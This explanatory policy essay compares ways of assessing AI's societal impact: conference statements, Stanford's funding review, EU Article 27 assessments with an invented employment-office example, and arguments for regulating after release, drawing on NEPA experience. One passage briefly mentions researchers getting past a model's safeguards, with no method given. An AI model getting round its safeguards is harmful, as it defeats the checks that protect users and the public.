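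Commercial interests may also affect what authors leave out. Barnett and colleagues looked at 25 prominent papers on music AI, 20 of which had at least one author from a company. Only 13 had an ethics statement, and only two of those statements discussed copyright infringement. At ISMIR, 13 of the 29 substantive statements discussed it. The researchers suspect that companies are wary of acknowledging the problem. The two groups of papers differ in other ways, so the comparison is only weak evidence, but a company that has trained a model on other people's songs has an obvious reason not to mention copyright.

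### How to avoid punishing candour

A conference can easily make this worse. If reviewers reject papers because of the risks that authors list, authors will list fewer risks.

Partnership on AI is a coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups. Its *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) proposes that ordinary reviewers assess how well authors discuss possible consequences, much as they already assess how well authors know the earlier literature. A separate group, with experts from several fields, would decide whether a paper is too risky to publish as it stands. This group wouldn't rely only on the authors' own list of risks, so authors who disclosed risks would be no worse off than those who hid them. It could ask the authors to remove some details, limit access to the code or release the work in stages, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2.

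The coalition's other recommendations apply before a paper reaches a conference. It recommends that researchers report their motivation, the likely consequences and the computing power they used, and that they discuss consequences routinely. It also recommends that lab leaders review projects earlier and praise people who find problems.

This scheme is sensible, but it needs a lot of expert time in a field that is already short of reviewers. A detailed list of possible misuses can also help people who want to misuse the work. The coalition suggests cutting such passages from the published version while still showing them to reviewers.

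### Stanford's review before funding

By the time a conference sees a project, the authors have chosen their question, collected their data and finished their experiments. In 2020 Stanford University began to ask about consequences much earlier, when researchers apply for money. Its Ethics and Society Review covers grants from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI research, and works like this:

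1. Researchers submit a statement of at least a page with their grant proposal. They describe the risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They also set out principles that people in their field should follow to reduce these risks, and how their own project applies them.
2. The institute judges the proposals on merit and passes on only those it wants to fund.
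3. At least two panel members read each proposal, one from a related field and one with a different perspective. They write comments and rate their concern from 1 to 5, but the researchers don't see the rating.
4. The panel, which has included computer scientists, doctors, philosophers, historians and anthropologists, meets to discuss the most worrying proposals and decides which teams must respond.
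5. Those teams answer the comments in writing or at a meeting, sometimes more than once, and agree on changes with the panel.
6. The panel makes a recommendation. The institute takes the final decision and releases the money only after the review is complete.

At first, researchers would name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely. The panel wanted to know what they would do about it, so the organisers added the part about principles and design.

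One large project aimed to build AI tutors. The panel asked whether schools would use them to replace teachers, and the team committed to designing for classrooms with a teacher present. The panel also pointed out that a system rewarded for keeping students engaged might focus on those easiest to engage and neglect those most likely to drop out. The team promised to work with experts on equality in education throughout the project. These changes would have been much harder to make once the software existed.

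The panel was less successful with a project on stress sensors for the workplace. In their statement, the researchers mentioned oppressive employers but promised only to take privacy seriously. When the panel asked for specific safeguards, the team explained how it would protect its data but didn't address what employers might do with a commercial version. The researchers eventually agreed to explain the design's privacy features, and why they matter, in every paper from the project. The panel accepted this as appropriate to the level of risk. These explanations might influence other designers, but they wouldn't stop a manufacturer from leaving the features out.

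### What the first year showed

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked the researchers on all six large projects and ten of the small ones to respond to its comments, and eventually supported every proposal. For 26 of the 35 small projects, panel members raised at least one risk that the researchers hadn't mentioned. This is fairly good evidence that outsiders help identify risks, though it doesn't show that the added risks were serious.

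Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the researchers with small grants, and people from 23 of the 35 projects answered. Of the respondents, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their research. All were willing to go through it again, although 37% of those the panel hadn't asked to respond would do so only if they had to.

These are participants' own reports. If the review influenced none of the 12 projects that didn't answer, the share would be closer to 40%. The interviews also suggest the influence was often slight. Only four of the 16 researchers interviewed could name a specific change to their project, though one had rethought the main research question. Six others were at an early stage and expected the review to shape their work.

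Bernstein and colleagues designed the review they were evaluating, although they had outsiders carry out the interviews. They point out that they didn't measure attitudes beforehand and that a few researchers had applied partly because of the review. Researchers who hope for another grant from the same institute may also be reluctant to criticize its procedures.

Some participants wanted more from the review. One medical researcher complained that the panel hadn't helped decide whether a project's benefits outweighed its harms. This is the hardest part of an impact assessment, and the first version of Stanford's review left much of it to the applicants.

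By November 2024 the panel had reviewed over 160 proposals worth more than $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024). Bias came up in 80% of the institute's projects and deliberate misuse in 61%. One team planned a tool to diagnose certain cancers, and the review raised the concern that insurers could use it to deny claims, a risk that no test of the tool's accuracy would have revealed. Another team was working on software to predict whether new chemicals are toxic. The researchers realised from the examples in the instructions for the statement that somebody could use the software to design poisons.

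The people who run the review want the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major US funder of research, to do something similar. It already asks applicants how their work could benefit society, so it could also ask how the work could cause harm and recruit extra reviewers to judge the answers. An NSF review would reach far more researchers than one university's review can.

A British experiment suggests that asking researchers about societal impact wouldn't achieve much on its own. Prunkl and colleagues describe how a public funder asked nanoscience researchers to list the environmental, health and societal risks of their proposals. None of the researchers addressed future effects on society, and most listed minor risks such as laboratory safety. Applicants later said they had felt "out of their depth". The few who did better had involved specialists from other fields. Stanford's panel gives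 every team that kind of help, which probably matters as much as the early timing.

### Inside company labs

Companies can pay for their own research, so a review tied to public money would miss much of it. At NeurIPS in 2020, 39% of papers had at least one author from a company. Companies can also use a method in a product without publishing it, in which case a conference would not review it either.

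Deng and colleagues interviewed researchers who had worked at a total of 12 technology companies. Many thought that their research affected society only when it became part of a product, and that the product team should therefore assess it. But product teams often didn't tell the researchers what research they were using. One researcher mentioned non-disclosure agreements between teams in the same company. Another said that researchers "basically lose control" once a product team has their results.

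Waiting until publication to assess research doesn't work well in a company either. One researcher wrote a paper about the limitations of a model that describes images, but by the time the paper came out, the product team had already built the model into new features. Sixteen of the 25 researchers said they start thinking about a conference's impact statement only when the deadline is close.

Many of the companies whose staff Deng and colleagues interviewed held meetings to find positive uses for research but had no formal process for finding harms. Junior staff were especially reluctant to bring harms up. One worried that people, especially users under 18, might misuse a face-swapping program, but kept quiet because the manager was so excited about it. Another said that layoffs of AI ethics researchers had discouraged colleagues from speaking up. The interviewees weren't chosen at random,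 so their accounts don't show how common these problems are across the industry, but they do describe a conflict of interest that starts well before a launch.

The table compares the three places where a review can happen.

| Place of review | What researchers can still change | What the reviewer can withhold | What the review misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder | The question, data, partners and design | The grant | Research that needs no outside money |
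| Conference | The text, and sometimes the data or code | Acceptance of the paper | Work that researchers post elsewhere or never publish |
| Company | Almost everything until launch | Staff, computing power or permission to release | Whatever the company would rather not find |

For university research, funders offer the best combination of early review and leverage over researchers. Conferences are useful as a second check because projects change after they are funded. Companies could copy the Stanford model by tying the review to something their researchers need. Bernstein and colleagues suggest new positions, and computing power would probably work too. It also helps if senior people read the assessments. An expert consulted by Deng and colleagues said that assessments in one organisation improved drastically after researchers learned that their managers and some top executives would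 see them.

### Theory and bulk output

Work with no evident use is much harder to review. In the NeurIPS experiment, researchers opted out of the statement for a quarter of theory papers, compared with 2% of papers on applications. Some theorists wrote that they couldn't foresee any consequences, which may have been true. For example, a new version of gradient descent, the procedure by which most AI models learn, could end up in almost any product.

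Researchers usually know what their method makes cheaper or easier. If it cuts the cost of training a certain kind of model from $1 million to $100,000, they can't predict who will use it, but they can point out that many more organisations will be able to afford such a model, including some that nobody would want to have one. Partnership on AI recommends that researchers concentrate on what their own work adds, cite others for the general risks, and write more when the advance is bigger. For a proof that makes nothing cheaper or easier, "not applicable" is an honest answer, and a page of speculation would waste readers' time.

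AI-written research creates a different problem. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. OpenAI didn't need approval from a grant panel or a conference to post the manuscripts. Stanford's panel, which reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, would have needed almost 18 years to review all 722 at that pace.

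Even with enough reviewers, writing 722 separate impact statements would make little sense. Most would read "not applicable", and if the model wrote them too, no researcher would have done the thinking that supporters of impact statements value. The larger effects come from the batch as a whole, which shows what the model can do and may change how mathematicians work and how journals cope with submissions. OpenAI could assess those effects once, before posting anything. It could also have experts pick out the few results with possible practical uses, such as a method that weakens a common form of encryption, and review those individually. But no funder or conference can make a company do this, so for bulk output the developer would have to take on the duty itself, or the law would have to impose it.

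### The objection from academic freedom

Many researchers dislike the idea of a committee judging their work by its possible effects on society. They may feel pressure to study only things with an obvious benefit, although much useful technology came from basic research that had no foreseeable application. Reviewers may also mistake harmless work for dangerous work, or reject a project because they dislike its politics.

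Partnership on AI replies that researchers have the same moral obligations as everyone else, especially in matters they know better than others. Society also funds research partly because of its expected effects, so it seems odd to consider only the good ones. The coalition agrees that researchers should publish most work as widely as possible and wants restrictions only in rare cases.

This reply is a good defence of requiring researchers to think about consequences and write them down, since a page about possible harm doesn't stop anybody from doing research. It is a weaker defence of letting funders and conferences refuse work. Prunkl and colleagues cite several studies in which the decisions of human-subjects boards varied widely, and those boards have a narrower question to answer. Judgements about effects on society would probably vary more. In 2015 the organisers of SIGCOMM, a conference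 on computer networks, had long debates about a paper whose researchers had measured internet censorship through thousands of people's browsers without asking them. They published it with a note at the top about the ethical problems. The debates were about the researchers' own conduct, which is much easier to judge than what strangers might do with a result years later.

Mistakes would also be common because dangerous papers are rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that a conference has 1,900 good papers, of which ten are really dangerous. Its excellent reviewers catch eight of the ten and wrongly flag only 2% of the others, which is 38 papers. More than four out of five of the 46 flagged papers are then harmless. If a flag means rejection, the conference rejects 38 harmless papers to stop eight dangerous ones, whose authors can still post them online. If a flag means a conversation with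 the authors, as it does at Stanford, the 38 harmless papers are delayed by perhaps a few weeks.

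## The view that deployers and affected people should assess

Some people think deployers should assess a system's societal impact together with the people it affects. An organisation about to use a system already knows which decisions it wants help with and whom they concern, whereas people who review research have to guess at uses that don't exist yet.

Suppose a developer sells a tool that predicts how long job seekers will stay out of work, and has tested it on national records. An employment office that buys the tool knows that the last bus to the local industrial estate leaves at six, so people without cars can't take evening shifts there. A job seeker may know, as neither the developer nor the office does, that people with bad backs leave the health question blank because they fear losing benefits. The same tool could work well in one town and badly in the next, and hardly anybody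 from elsewhere could say why in advance.

The EU's AI Act relies on this reasoning. According to one of its recitals (explanatory passages that accompany the articles), deployers can identify significant risks that nobody foresaw during development, because they know more about the context and the people involved (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*). This knowledge can matter a great deal. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) warns that AI can profoundly affect people's rights when organisations use it to decide who receives public benefits or asylum.

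A deployer usually assesses a product after it is on the market. An employment office, for example, can refuse to buy a tool or limit its use, but can't redesign it. Still, the assessment comes before the tool affects anyone in the office's town, which makes it a valuable second check on a product built for one use. It helps much less with published model weights, because someone who downloads them to commit fraud won't assess the impact first.

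### What Article 27 requires

Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty begins on December 2, 2027. It covers most of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including hiring, education and welfare, but exempts critical infrastructure, which is also on the list.

For the uses it covers, the article requires assessments from public bodies and from private organisations that provide public services, for example in healthcare or housing. It also requires them from any deployer, such as a bank or insurer, that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to set prices for life and health insurance.

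Most other private deployers don't have to do this assessment. Article 27 requires a public employment office to assess a tool that ranks job seekers, but it doesn't require a supermarket chain to assess software it uses to reject job applicants, even though hiring is on the high-risk list. The article also leaves out the cancer software from the earlier examples. It covers only systems that are high-risk because they are on the list, and the Act treats medical devices as high-risk because they are regulated products. A hospital therefore doesn't have to assess the effects of such software under Article 27, even though it would know more about them than almost any other deployer.

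The current wording, which RGPD's *Article 27 Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* reproduces, sets out six things the deployer must describe:

- the process in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the people and groups it will probably affect
- the specific risks of harm to them
- how humans will oversee the system
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

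The deployer then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. If the deployer later considers any of the six descriptions out of date, it must update them. The deployer makes that judgement itself, so an office that never checks how its tool is performing may never find a reason to update anything.

The EU amended the article in 2026, keeping the six descriptions but changing how the rights assessment overlaps with data protection assessments (official text on EUR-Lex). Under the old wording, the rights assessment had to "complement" the data protection one. Now a deployer can refer to or copy the relevant sections of its data protection assessment wherever they already meet the new duty. This saves a small office from describing the same database twice. But it may encourage offices to treat the rights assessment as an appendix to a privacy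 document, even though privacy is only a small part of what can go wrong when software decides who gets a job coach.

### The draft template

Deployers will have to use a standard template, and the European Commission published a draft of it on November 16, 2026. The Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* explains that its AI Office wrote the questions with help from the Agency for Fundamental Rights and followed the structure of Article 27. The template comes with a draft notice on who has to do an assessment, when, and how the duty relates to the developer's obligations. The Commission also plans an online version that is easy to fill in.

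Anyone can comment until January 15, 2027. ENNHRI (2025), a network of Europe's national human rights institutions, had asked for guidance and a meaningful public consultation, so the Commission has at least responded to both requests. But a two-month online consultation probably suits law firms and software vendors better than job seekers.

The AI Office also wants deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems, and gave them until December 4 to volunteer. If too many volunteer, it may choose a mix of uses, countries and organisation sizes. The trial could show which questions deployers can't answer, which is hard to tell from written comments.

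A deployer that wants to start earlier can choose among several methods. The Catalan network DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* combines the data protection and rights assessments in 64 pages. *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) reports that APDCAT, the Catalan data protection authority, has released a free program that rates each affected right on four risk indicators. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) describes a third method, for EU-funded researchers, as aligned with the AI Act, though it isn't official guidance.

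The researchers' method rates the likelihood and severity of harm to each right on a four-level scale. Rijo's *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (2026) reports that the method uses no numeric scores and doesn't average across rights. This avoids a weakness of Canada's questionnaire, in which mild answers on other subjects can lower the rating of a system with one grave effect. The method also fits the Act, which defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

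### An employment office fills in the form

Suppose 40,000 people register with a public employment office each year, and 8,000 of them would still be out of work a year later without coaching. The office can coach 10,000 people. Caseworkers currently choose who gets a place, and half of those 8,000 get one. The office wants to use a tool that ranks people by their predicted time out of work, and to coach those ranked highest. The table shows how the office might answer. The case and its numbers are invented.

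| What Article 27 requires | The office's first answer |
|---|---|
| Process | The tool ranks job seekers, and the office offers coaching to those with the highest rank |
| Duration and frequency | Three years, with a new ranking every month |
| People affected | All registered job seekers, especially carers, recent migrants and people in poor health |
| Risks of harm | Some people rank too low and miss out on coaching |
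| Human oversight | A caseworker checks every ranking and can change it |
| If harm occurs | Job seekers can complain, and a named manager can switch the tool off |

The second and fifth answers conflict, even though the assessment would look complete. If the office has 20,000 people on its books in a typical month and a caseworker spends four minutes checking each ranking, the checks take 16,000 hours a year, or the work of about ten full-time staff. If the office hasn't budgeted for this work, caseworkers will probably approve most rankings without reading them. The office could instead rank people every three months, or check only the rankings close to the cut-off.

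The fourth answer is too vague to be useful. Suppose the office asks around and learns about the blank health questions. Of the 8,000 people who most need coaching, 2,000 have a health problem they don't declare. Caseworkers often notice it in conversation, so 1,000 of these people get a place today. The tool has no data on the problem and would pick only 400 of them, but it would pick 4,800 of the other 6,000, compared with 3,000 today.

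The tool would raise the number of people in need who get coaching from 4,000 to 5,200. Among them, 600 fewer people with hidden health problems would get it, and 1,800 more of the others would. The office should now report the decrease, but none of the six descriptions requires it to report the increase. An official at the surveillance authority who read only the risks would see a tool that takes help away from sick people, and might well think the office should drop it. The office could probably do even better by keeping the tool and letting caseworkers fill some of the places after talking to people.

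### What the article leaves out

Leaving out benefits is a serious gap, because no one can decide whether to go ahead from an assessment that counts only harms. Article 27 also doesn't require a baseline, and neither does the ISO template, so the office needn't record how well its caseworkers choose now.

The article also mostly leaves out effects beyond fundamental rights. If caseworkers stop choosing whom to coach, they may become worse at noticing who is in trouble, and the office would only find out when the tool broke down. An assessor could, with some effort, connect this loss of skill to somebody's rights, but nothing in the article prompts the office to look for it.

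Separate assessments would not show what happens when many offices buy the same tool, either. Today, if one office misjudges a job seeker who then moves to a different town, the office there might judge them more accurately. If every office in the country uses the same ranking, the second office makes the same mistake.

Finally, nobody has to approve the result. Under Article 27, the office notifies the authority but doesn't have to wait for an answer. The authority can use its other powers under the Act if a system looks dangerous, so an alarming assessment could still lead it to act. But that depends on whether its staff have the time to read the forms and the expertise to understand them.

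### How affected people can take part

The office learned about the blank health questions by asking around, which it didn't have to do. According to a recital to the Act, deployers "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations, but Article 27 doesn't require this. DPD en xarxa's template does have a heading for the opinion of the people whose data the office would use.

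The office could involve people through a panel similar to the Danish consensus conferences. It could pay 15 job seekers for two days, let them question the developer and some caseworkers, and ask them to write down their concerns. But the 2,000 people with undeclared health problems are only 5% of those who register, so if the office picks 15 people at random, there is a 46% chance that the panel will include none of them. The office would need to pick 59 people to bring that chance below 5%.

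Even a large panel might miss problems that people keep private. Someone who hid a bad back from the office won't want to talk about it at a meeting the office has organised. A patients' group or a trade union could raise the problem without exposing anyone, so it makes sense to invite representatives as well as individuals.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal for medical images gives a panel more influence. Firms that want the images would discuss the likely benefits and harms of their project with patients, and the committee that controls the data would consider the completed assessment when deciding whether to grant access. Like Stanford's review of grant proposals, this ties the assessment to something the applicant wants, so a firm that ignored the patients would risk being denied the data. The employment office doesn't face this risk because it controls its own data.

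Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali propose a more structured method in *ECHO*. They think experts may consider too narrow a range of harms and that laypeople can point out everyday consequences the experts overlook. Their method starts from known kinds of bias, each of which arises at a particular stage of building or using a system. They chose this over simply asking people what worries them about AI because the answers to that question tend to be hard to connect to anything a developer could change.

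One of these is measurement bias, which occurs when a system relies on a poor stand-in for what matters. The employment tool has this bias because it treats a blank health question as good health. The method, applied to this tool, would work roughly as follows:

1. The researchers list the people who build, use or depend on the tool, including those with no say in it.
2. They write a vignette, a short invented scenario, for each kind of bias. In one, a warehouse worker with a bad back leaves the health question blank and ends up near the bottom of the ranking.
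3. Participants and a language model judge which harms could follow. The possible harms range from a lost opportunity or worse service to damage to relationships, stereotyping and effects on society as a whole.
4. The researchers put the answers in a table called an ethical matrix, which shows which harms people expect from each bias and who would suffer them.

Tantalaki and colleagues tried the method on disease diagnosis and hiring. The harms that people expected from a bias varied with the setting, and some of the links had statistical support. For deployers, this suggests that a list of harms drawn up for hospitals would be a poor guide for an employer.

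But the participants were judging invented scenarios, so the trial shows which harms people find plausible, not which ones would occur. It also doesn't show whether a developer or deployer would change anything in response. Tantalaki and colleagues call the patterns exploratory, and they accept that language models can't capture people's lived experience. A busy office might be tempted to ask only the language model because it is quick and cheap, and would then miss what people who have claimed benefits know from experience.

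### When deployers can't get the facts

A deployer knows the place where it will use an AI system but may know very little about the system itself. *AI Governance Behind the Scenes* (Berrick, 2024), a report for the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, draws on conversations with more than 60 companies. Many had trouble getting the information they needed from model developers and system vendors. Companies also struggled to anticipate risks and to tell whether they had reduced them to an acceptable level.

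These findings are only indirect evidence about deployers, because Berrick doesn't separate deployers from developers. The findings also come from private companies, including leading firms with senior privacy staff. A town's employment office would probably find it even harder to get answers from a large software company.

Berrick suggests asking fewer questions, finding somebody at the supplier who can answer them, and considering another product if necessary. The threat to buy another product works best before the office signs a contract, when it can put its questions in the call for tenders and make the answers a condition of the sale. If it starts its assessment a month after buying, it has to rely on the supplier's goodwill.

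The law helps somewhat, since developers of high-risk systems must supply instructions for use and Article 27 requires deployers to take the developer's information into account. The office would be in a worse position if it adapted a general-purpose chatbot to rank job seekers. It would then normally take on the legal duties of a developer itself. The chatbot's original developer would have to hand over documentation, explain known limitations and provide technical access, but it could avoid this duty by clearly specifying in its terms of use that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

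Deployers can also find out a good deal without the developer's help. The employment office could run the tool on records from three years ago and compare its ranking with who stayed out of work, taking into account who had coaching. This would show how often the tool is wrong for local people, which the developer's national figures can't. It wouldn't reveal the hidden health problems if they were never recorded, so the office would still have to talk to people. A small office may not have anyone who can run such a test.

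Article 27 allows a deployer, in similar cases, to rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the developer. If 200 small offices buy the same tool, it would be wasteful for each to describe its training data. But an office that copies the developer's whole assessment leaves out what it knows about its own town, and that knowledge was the reason for giving it the task. Berrick reports that some companies already use one assessment for several comparable uses, and that it is unclear when uses are comparable. A sensible rule would let offices share the technical parts but require each to write its own account of the people affected and the risks to them.

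### Participation without power

Deployers have conflicts of interest too. Suppose the tool saves the employment office €1 million a year in staff time. The office keeps the money, while some job seekers lose their coaching places. An office under pressure to cut its budget has as much reason for wishful thinking as a company with a product to launch. Involving job seekers is meant to correct for this, but the office can hold a panel without changing anything in response.

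How much this matters depends on why the assessment would otherwise go wrong. If the managers don't know about the hidden health problems, even a panel with no power can help, because the managers don't want to leave sick people without coaching and can fix the problem fairly cheaply. If the managers want to use the ranking to decide whose benefits to cut, they already know that job seekers will object, and hearing the objections at a meeting probably won't change their minds.

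A veto would give the panel real power, but 15 people would be deciding for 40,000. Those who would get coaching only if the tool is used don't know who they are, so they are unlikely to argue for it. People who expect to lose out have a much stronger reason to take part.

Requiring the office to reply seems a better compromise. It would answer each of the panel's objections in writing and send the answers to the surveillance authority with the completed template, much as American agencies had to respond to comments on their environmental statements. The office could still go ahead, but if a harm the panel had warned about then occurred, job seekers who complained or went to court could show that the office had known of the risk. National human rights institutions, which ENNHRI considers particularly well placed to advise on these assessments, could help the panel write its objections and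 check whether the replies answer them.

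## The view that rules should act after release instead

All the arrangements described so far require someone to assess an AI system before others can use it. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that developers should be able to release their work first and that the law should deal with harm when it occurs. He calls this permissionless innovation.

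*Getting AI Innovation Culture Right* (Thierer, 2023) presents a choice between two defaults for regulating AI. Under the precautionary principle, regulators presume that a new system is harmful until its developer proves it safe, whereas permissionless innovation presumes that it is safe until somebody proves otherwise. An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, says that permissionless innovation allows intervention only "in a post hoc or restitutionary manner", which means stopping harm after it occurs and making whoever caused it pay.

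Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* explains that, under Thierer's approach, the government would still enforce existing laws and would help industries regulate themselves through "soft law", meaning standards that nobody can enforce in court. According to R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, he thinks experiments should go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat.

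The courtroom comparison fits a licensing authority better than a duty to assess, because a start-up under such a duty must publish its reasoning but can then launch without anyone's permission. Still, opponents have reason to worry that the duty could become a permit system, because lawsuits turned environmental review into something like one.

### The case for releasing first

The argument begins with the Collingridge dilemma. If nobody can know the effects of a young technology, an assessor can only guess, and lawmakers may restrict something useful because of a speculative fear. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article in a Harvard law journal, accepts that legislating early is sometimes sensible but argues that the urge to do so is more often stronger than the reasons for it.

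But people who don't know a technology's effects don't know its benefits either, so ignorance alone is no reason to release it. The argument also depends on new technologies usually doing much more good than harm, which defenders of permissionless innovation believe. The Daily Economy's *Regulating AI Violates the Bourgeois Bargain*, for example, warns in its subtitle that regulating AI will make people poorer. Technology may well do much more good than harm on average, but an average is a poor guide to a release that is unlike earlier ones.

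The argument about delay is stronger. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the cancer software from the earlier examples would let hospitals find 600 more tumours early each year. A six-month assessment would then deprive 300 patients of an early diagnosis. If it had a 10% chance of uncovering a flaw that would have hidden 2,000 tumours, it would save 200 early diagnoses on average, so the start-up should launch without it. Nobody could name the 300 patients, which is why they rarely count in public debate. But a six-week assessment that was just as likely to find the flaw would prevent only about 70 early diagnoses and would be well worth doing. The harm caused by delay is therefore a good argument for quick assessments, and for starting them while engineers are still building the product.

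Opponents also argue that assessment favours large firms, which can spread the cost over more sales. *The high price of regulating AI* criticises American states for replacing targeted law with broad compliance duties. If a start-up sells in 20 states and each requires its own $40,000 assessment, it pays $800,000, as much as a company a thousand times its size. A single form that all 20 states accepted would remove most of that cost, and so would a short form for minor products.

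Finally, defenders of releasing first expect developers to correct mistakes faster once people are using a system, because millions of users try things that testers don't think of. For example, after researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic brought the model back online with a new filter within three weeks of the government's letter. Anthropic could do this because the model ran on its own servers.

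### Doubting assessment without rejecting it

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) share some of these doubts but want something different. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations can change. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025.

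Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can buy valuable time to shape a technology's effects, but they object to preserving the status quo as a goal in itself, as when people resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They also say that clinical trials could hold up new medicines even if AI speeds up their discovery, and ask how drug testing could be faster and more efficient. They want to reform this check, whereas Thierer's default would have fewer such checks.

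They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If that is right, holding one model back protects people only briefly, and preparing hospitals and courts for all such models might be a better use of effort than predicting the effects of one. This is a reason to expect less from pre-release assessment, but it doesn't rule it out.

### How long environmental review takes

NEPA has required assessments for more than fifty years. The latest official figures are in *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025), from the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees the law. For environmental impact statements finished in 2024, the median time from the first public notice to the final document was 2.2 years, down from 3.6 years in 2019. Congress set a two-year limit in 2023, and agencies finished 41% of the 2024 statements within two years,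 although many of these had begun before the limit existed. Of the 1,903 statements since 2010, 15 took between 13 and 14 years.

The statements are also long. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Length of Environmental Impact Statements (2013-2018)* (2020) gives an average of 661 pages and a median of 447, excluding appendices. The appendices averaged another 1,042 pages. Zapatka and Landau (2026), in *NEPA by the Numbers*, found that the median for energy projects fell from 260 pages to 212 after Congress set page limits in 2023. They count every 500 words of the main text as a page, so their figures aren't comparable with the council's.

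According to the council, about 99% of reviews use one of two forms shorter than a full statement. Zapatka and Landau found that 91% of energy reviews used the shorter of the two, which usually takes days or weeks, though many of these reviews concerned research grants and administrative tasks.

### How much of the delay comes from the review

A long review doesn't delay a project much if the project would have to wait anyway. *Environmental impact assessments not the main barrier to timely forest management* (Struthers, Murenbeeld and Williamson, 2023) found that environmental review of US Forest Service projects took about one-fifth of the planned implementation time. For most projects, the agency took at least as long to award the first contracts and begin work.

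An older survey reported by the Congressional Research Service gives similar results. Respondents at the Forest Service and the departments of Defense and the Interior blamed delays on factors outside the review 68% to 84% of the time, although agencies that write reviews may prefer to blame something else. Ruple, Pleune and Heiny cite this survey in *Evidence-Based Recommendations for Improving National Environmental Policy Act Implementation* and also analyze more than 41,000 Forest Service decisions. The type of review, the activity, the region and the starting year together explained only 25% of the variation in how long reviews took. This figure doesn't measure how much of a project's delay the review causes. Ruple and colleagues attribute much of the delay to tight budgets, staff turnover, slow applicants and other laws.

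The Center for Progressive Reform's *Permitting Reform and the Incidence of NEPA as a Source of "Delays"* looked at more than 40 documents and also concluded that review is rarely the main cause of delays. But its main figures are the same ones cited above (one-fifth, and 68% to 84%), so it adds less independent evidence than the number of documents suggests.

Critics of NEPA have some good replies. A post on the blog Noahpinion points out that the Forest Service finishes its statements faster than most of the agencies that review clean energy projects. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants to reform the law, argues that agencies lack staff largely because the standards for reviews have become so hard to meet. If so, the law causes some of the delay that researchers attribute to staffing.

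The official figures also cover only the time up to the final statement, and most lawsuits begin after that. Resources for the Future's *Delays to Wind and Solar Energy Projects* found that a third of the solar projects and half of the wind projects with a completed statement faced a court challenge. The House Natural Resources Committee (2025), which is critical of the law, says a case about a statement takes an average of 4.2 years to resolve. A project that spent 2.2 years in review and then faced a lawsuit of average length could wait more than six years for a final decision.

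None of these shares would apply to AI. A forest project needs contractors and machinery, so the review is a small part of a long schedule. If a developer needs six months to prepare a product for launch, a 2.2-year review would take up about 80% of the total time, and a two-week review about 7%.

### The Seven County decision

How long a review takes depends partly on how far the assessor must trace consequences. The US Supreme Court addressed this in a 2025 case about a railway.

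Seven counties in Utah wanted an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin. The Surface Transportation Board, which approves new railways, wrote an environmental impact statement of more than 3,600 pages and approved the line in December 2021. An appeals court threw out the approval because it found that the Board hadn't sufficiently considered the extra oil drilling in the basin or refining on the Gulf Coast. When the Supreme Court ruled, almost three and a half years after the approval, construction hadn't begun.

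On May 29, 2025, the justices voted 8 to 0 to reverse the appeals court's decision, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*. Three of the eight agreed with the result for different reasons. The majority held that an agency doesn't have to assess the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place from the one under review. It also told courts to defer substantially to agencies about what a statement should cover. Justice Kavanaugh called NEPA "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" in the opinion, which Rieders Travis' *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration* reprints in part.

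An agency may still choose to look further, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the ruling gives individual agencies more authority over the scope of their reviews. The White House council had withdrawn its government-wide rules on reviews in April 2025, before the ruling, and made the withdrawal final in January 2026. ENR's *Trump White House Rules to Implement NEPA Reviews Are Officially Rescinded* (2026) reports that agencies must still carry out reviews and that each must write its own rules.

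*A Critical Analysis of the Seven County Opinion*, a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, accuses the Court of ignoring the statute's text to reach a policy goal. The increase in drilling was also easy to foresee, because the railway's purpose was to move oil. The Court's limit therefore excludes some effects that an assessor could predict quite well.

The ruling isn't about AI, but a duty to assess AI would need some limit. If lawmakers copied the ruling's limit, an assessment of cancer software would still cover whether radiologists become careless, since that is an effect of the software itself. An assessment of a general-purpose model would leave out most society-level effects, because they come from what other companies do with the model. That assessment would be much shorter and harder to challenge in court, and the developer would be writing about things it knows. But it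 would omit much of what people want to learn from a societal assessment.

### How liability would work

If nobody has to assess a release in advance, more is left to the courts afterwards. In negligence law, an injured person normally has to show that the developer didn't take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. The prospect of paying damages is supposed to make developers careful before release, even when no assessment is required.

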